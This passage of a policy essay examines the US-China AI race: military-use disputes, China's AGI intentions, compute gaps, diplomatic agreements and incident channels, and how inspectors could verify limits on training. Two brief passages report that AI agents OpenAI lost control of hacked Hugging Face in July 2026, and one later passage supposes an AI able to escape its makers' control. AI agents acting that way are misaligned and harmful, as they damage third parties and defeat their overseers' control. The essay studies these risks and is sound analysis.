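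On military uses, however, the government pushed for fewer limits. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use. Competition between companies added to the pressure from rivalry between nations, because a government that wanted fewer limits could turn to another supplier.

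### Is China racing for advanced AI?

Much of this policy assumes that China is trying to reach advanced AI first. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, University of Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that it is not. They say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is near, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national goal. Beijing wants AI in factories, offices and public services, to help the economy move away from cheap exports. They find no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, and conclude that the race is between American companies.

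Transformer's article supports this with more recent material, but it is not an independent check because its writer is working on a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Beijing also has not moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. Chinese companies have far less money than American ones. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from investors and its share listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

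The strongest evidence on the other side from 2026 is China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March. It commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", so the goal now appears in one of the state's main planning documents. The wording is cautious, with no method or deadline. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have been more open about wanting to build AGI. Chinese companies could therefore be racing even if their government is not, which is largely how the American race began.

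Older signs of state interest are ambiguous. In 2018 President Xi told officials to "occup[y] the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025 Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of support for the AI industry, and Reuters reported that China had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. The Chinese government might have done all of this even if it wanted AI mainly for its factories.

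Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, and the Soviet germ weapons programme shows how much a state can hide. But assuming that a secret programme exists can also be a mistake, as the American missile scare of the late 1950s showed. A large secret project would at least need many chips, which are harder to hide than a change of policy.

Another problem with Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is that China may be holding back because it has no choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese developers would be unwise to put all their resources into ever larger models. Supporters of export controls could reply that the controls are working and that China, despite its present restraint, would race if it had the chips.

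Ó hÉigeartaigh's case weakens the claim that China is already racing, but it does less to weaken Aschenbrenner's forecast that China will start racing once its leaders grasp what is at stake. American policy might help make that forecast come true. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, even though, in Ó hÉigeartaigh's words, the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America saw a small example at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where one Chinese participant said the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

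Chinese developers seem to promise less on safety than the leading American ones. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got failing marks for safety frameworks in a comparison covered by Axios, because they publish none. This is a reason to worry that they aren't careful enough, but it isn't evidence that they are hurrying to build AGI.

### How far behind China is

Computing power is one of the few parts of the race that outsiders can estimate. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site is one of the largest in China. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips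 use more energy for the same work.

Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times the capacity of the Chinese site. If the Chinese site's capacity doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes for total computing power, it would take about 23 months to match Colossus 2's current capacity, and the American site might also have grown by then. This compares single sites, not countries, and leaves out any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

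The gap in ability is also smaller than the gap in computing suggests. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that chip controls raised the cost of AI development in China, but that companies adapted with permitted chips, better software and models that need less computing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke credit Chinese developers with setting the world standard for models that anyone can download.

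Still, the United States appears to have more room to be careful than talk of a neck-and-neck race suggests. In the 2013 model, when everyone's capability is known, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. But the United States leads as a country, and no single American company is far ahead of the others. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a strong competitor in the same city, and Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead does not apply if another American company is close behind. To use the national lead for safety work, the US government would have to make American companies slow down together. It could do that without China's agreement for as long as the lead lasted.

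## What governments have agreed on AI, and whose agreement would be needed

Slowing Chinese companies as well as American ones would take an agreement. The United States and China have discussed the risks of AI on and off since 2023. So far they have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about accidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions, but they have not agreed to limit what either may build.

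### From Bletchley to Washington

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. It warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it obliged nobody to hold back a model. The declaration was valuable because the US and Chinese governments both acknowledged the danger. Models of self-interested restraint suggest that two states may hold back without trusting each other if both think racing is dangerous, although signing a warning is much easier than acting on it.

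American and Chinese diplomats met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks while Joe Biden was president.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check from outside whether the other is keeping this promise, because a launch system run by software may look the same as one run by officers. But checking matters less here than usual, since a government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. A government would most likely break the promise out of fear. If it expected a first strike to kill its leaders, it might want its missiles to fire back automatically. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic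 system for that purpose in the 1980s.

The next step took almost two years. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and calls for common safety standards grew. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two teams also discussed AI during their trade talks.

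Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what the two leaders had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
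| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the talks are not specifically about AI far more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The wording matters much less than the commitments. Both governments promised to exchange views, and neither promised to limit or inspect anything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

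### Would anyone use the incident channel?

The White House did not define what counts as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

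Suppose the agents OpenAI lost control of in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead of an American company. Beijing would see an attack from American computers and would have to guess whether anyone had ordered it. A quick message from Washington could explain that it was an accident. But a government planning a real attack would send the same message, so Beijing would need evidence, such as the agents' logs, before it could safely believe the explanation. Governments that distrust each other can use the channel to send a warning, but whether the warning helps may still depend on how much they trust each other.

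Analysts disagree about whether trust must come first. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that "substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said the alert system does not require strategic trust, because it starts from weaknesses both countries share. Sun's view fits the history better, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline while they were still hostile. Chen may be right about harder subjects such as AI weapons. But by November he was saying that easy deals, for example on farm trade, could build more trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

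China's record with direct lines is a better reason for doubt. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. A line to Beijing is of little use if Chinese officials show anger by not answering. Sun suggests that the two governments agree in advance who takes the calls, how serious an incident has to be and what happens next. Not answering would then at least break an agreed procedure.

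The arrangement also leaves out companies, as Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok. A developer would probably know about a runaway system before its government did. A company that expected to lose customers or face new rules might report late, which would delay any warning sent through the channel even if both governments were willing to use it.

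### November in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the AI dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be the dialogue's most useful step for safety so far, because a good test lowers the danger of a model whoever runs the test.

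Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or the opening of the incident channel, so it is unclear whether the governments kept to their November date. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

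The understanding goes further than the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Bessent described it in two ways. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" may start without a human. The second version would let an AI choose targets on its own once an officer had started the operation. Even the first might let an officer approve each target after looking at it for two seconds. Countries that wanted more precise rules had also made little progress. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in Spain endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

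### What each side says is in the way

The US and Chinese governments give different reasons for not going further. Each sees the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published before the Washington summit.

China's main complaint is about American limits on chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time to include chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China had already expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions in a call with Bessent, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Beijing says Washington wants to build an AI monopoly.

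The United States complains most about copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is far cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless.

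These complaints make an agreement harder to reach, and goodwill alone would not fix that. In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a slowdown that includes China and for continued limits on the chips China can buy. An American can consistently support both, because the limits provide more time if the talks fail. But to a Chinese official, the two requests together look like a request to stop while behind. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a Cold War playbook.

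Washington could offer China chips in return for inspections and restraint, much like Stafford and Trager's bargain between leader and laggard. A supporter of the export controls would reply that chips already delivered would still work if China broke the deal. The offer may also be losing its value. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence, because it wants to build its own.

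The Trump administration also objects to regulation itself. Trump fears that regulating American companies would let China get ahead, but a limit on both countries would hold China back too. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has an objection that applies even to a joint limit. He supports dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Trump took the same position in Shenzhen, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

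China and the United States may differ less in their willingness to make an agreement than their public positions suggest. China is behind, so it would gain more from a joint pause, and it gives up nothing by talking about safety while Washington refuses to negotiate limits. Nobody has tested how China would respond to a proposal for inspectors in its data centres.

Before the September summit, Samm Sacks thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the leaders could "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". The summit met that lower standard, but it did not bring the two countries much closer to the verified agreement required by one version of the claim that cooperation must come before safety.

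### What inspectors could check

Negotiators could choose among three main things to check: the number of chips each side has, the buildings that house them, and the training runs done on them.

Chips are the easiest to count because few companies make the best ones. A register could record each chip's serial number when it leaves the factory, who buys it and where it goes. The chip could later help to confirm its location by answering a coded question from a server, which times the answer. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal had 5 milliseconds each way and light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device.

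Limiting AI training by counting chips could work even if inspectors lost track of a few chips, but not if they lost track of thousands. An Nvidia H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a developer might use 40 percent. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, would take about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand H100s could finish it in about a month, but the 16 that the draft would let an owner keep unmonitored would need almost five years.

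The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A tenth of those 140,000 chips, gathered in one place, could complete a training run ten times MIRI's ceiling in about three weeks. But China has never promised to stop these imports, so the estimate is better evidence of how badly one country counts chips alone than of how well two could count them together. A register would still leave out chips sold before it began, and the United States would have to rely on China for the number of chips Huawei makes.

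Large data centres are hard to hide, because satellites can see their construction, power lines and cooling equipment. Smaller ones are harder to identify, since ten thousand H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations in a month, need only about 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres use. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit on training than a low one. Enforcing a low limit like MIRI's would depend on counting chips and visiting sites. Developers can also split a training run among several sites, though this slows it somewhat.

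On-site inspectors could count machines and check the power supply, but they could not tell by looking at the chips whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors might also steal the model or identify targets for a missile strike, a problem that the 1946 talks never solved.

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors would need records. In a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally store a trace of the model they were working on. A developer would hand over a log of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched. They would not have to examine every chip. If a developer secretly used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run and inspectors checked 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one of those chips would be

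1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The random sample that inspectors check would not have to grow with the number of chips, so a site with a million chips would take little more work to inspect than one with ten thousand. But random checks cover only the chips inspectors know about. The chips would also need to resist tampering by a government with physical access to them, a far higher standard than protecting them from thieves.

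Even perfect records of large training runs would miss some progress. Better algorithms do not show up in electricity use. A developer can also improve a finished model by having it attempt millions of problems and rewarding its successes, and most of that computing looks like ordinary use. Distillation needs much less computing than the original training did, so if the American accusations are true, China has narrowed the gap partly by a method that a limit on large runs would hardly restrict.

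Counting chips and watching large sites could probably begin soon, because manufacturers already keep sales records and governments already have satellites. These checks could support a limit on the very largest projects. They could not rule out that someone was making a smaller model more dangerous, so the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had reason to ask for work on better tools.

### Two countries, or the few that make the chips

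The United States and China have nearly all the companies that could soon build advanced AI, so an agreement between them could stop most dangerous projects. They could also start quickly because they wouldn't have to wait for other countries. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 test ban on their own, and more than a hundred countries joined afterwards. MIRI's proposed treaty would also begin with a few countries and add others later.

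The United States and China do not make all their own chips. Taiwan's TSMC produces most of the world's advanced processors, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. If these four governments stayed outside an agreement, the United States and China could count the chips they already had but not the supply of new ones, and a company could move to a country with no limits.

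If the four countries joined an agreement, inspectors could track new chips from the factory. The Netherlands and Japan have some practice, since they joined American restrictions on selling chip-making machines to China in 2023. But because those restrictions used the supply chain against China, Beijing would want proof that the same companies were counting American chips just as strictly.

China claims Taiwan and would be very unlikely to sign a treaty alongside the Taiwanese government. Neither government has proposed it, but TSMC might report its production to a technical body without Taiwan becoming a member, which would let both governments avoid the question of sovereignty.

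The chip makers' influence will not last forever. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", but China is spending heavily to catch up. Once it can make enough good chips with its own machines, Dutch and Taiwanese records will reveal little about Chinese computing. An agreement that relied on those records would have to put inspectors in Chinese factories before that happens.

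Some poorer countries already matter because of the data centres they host. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on rented American chips. The new American rule on overseas data centres addresses this kind of use by denying licences to sellers. But an agreement to limit training would need Malaysia, the Gulf states and other hosts to let inspectors in, and they would want something in return for turning away customers.

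### What developing countries ask for

The United States and China together have little more than a fifth of the world's people. If they ran a 5 percent risk of losing control of a superintelligence, everyone else would face that risk too, with no say in the decision and perhaps little of the benefit. Ord makes the same objection to the wartime check on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

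Developing countries have been largely absent from the talks. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international efforts on AI governance outside the United Nations and found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of them. It also reported that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train big AI models was in a developing country.

Many of their governments worry less about superintelligence than about missing out on AI. They want computing power, training for their people and models that work in their languages. They also have reason to suspect that rules made in the name of safety will keep the technology in the hands of those who already have it. India refused to join the nuclear non-proliferation treaty for much the same reason, because the treaty permanently restricted nuclear weapons to the countries that already had them.

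Three recent offers respond to these complaints:

- **The UN panel and dialogue.** In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and a yearly dialogue open to every country. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. The panel covers only civilian uses and may not tell governments what to do.
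- **India's summit.** In February 2026 India hosted the first meeting in the series that began at Bletchley to take place in a developing country. Almost 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration about spreading AI's benefits. It is voluntary.
- **China's organisation.** In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. It would help poorer countries to develop and use AI. It would also give China a larger part in writing the rules and probably more customers for its technology.

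These offers give developing countries a voice and some help, but no power over what American and Chinese companies build. The UN panel may be the most useful for safety, because it has members from both countries and might convince each government of the danger more easily than the other side's scientists could. But it may have little influence in Washington, given the American vote.

China also offers its strongest models for anyone to download. A ministry or university in a poor country can run one without asking permission from Beijing or paying an American company. An agreement that stopped developers from publishing dangerous models would take this option away from developing countries, and a seat on a panel would be poor compensation. Cheap access to tested models, modeled on the non-proliferation bargain, might be enough for many of them.

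### When safety would depend on everyone

Most countries could not train a leading model today, so safety does not yet require their cooperation. This will change as computing power spreads and methods improve. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of ability had been halving about every eight months.

Suppose that the first AI able to escape its makers' control costs $10 billion to train, and that the cost keeps halving every eight months. After two years, an equally capable system would cost $1.25 billion, which only rich countries and large companies could afford. After four years it would cost about $160 million, which dozens of governments could afford. After six years it would cost about $20 million, and an agreement would have to cover thousands of companies. Cheaper chips would shorten these times, while limits on research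 into better algorithms would lengthen them.

A late imitator might be less dangerous than the first builder because the leading countries might by then have better defences, including more capable AI that they had learned to control. Those defences would help more against cyberattacks, which defenders can often block once they know the method, than against an engineered disease, where one successful attack could kill millions before a vaccine was ready. How soon everyone's cooperation matters for safety depends on whether defences improve faster than dangerous abilities become cheap to develop.

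The United States and China could make a first agreement without waiting for 190 governments, and insisting that all of them join first could give the two powers an excuse to keep racing. But they would need the chip-making countries to join almost at once, and the countries that host large data centres soon after. Perhaps a few years would pass before the remaining countries could defeat the agreement by refusing to join. Those countries would be easiest to persuade during that time, because a government that has not yet built anything dangerous has less to give up, and one that helped write the rules has less reason to shelter companies that want to escape them.
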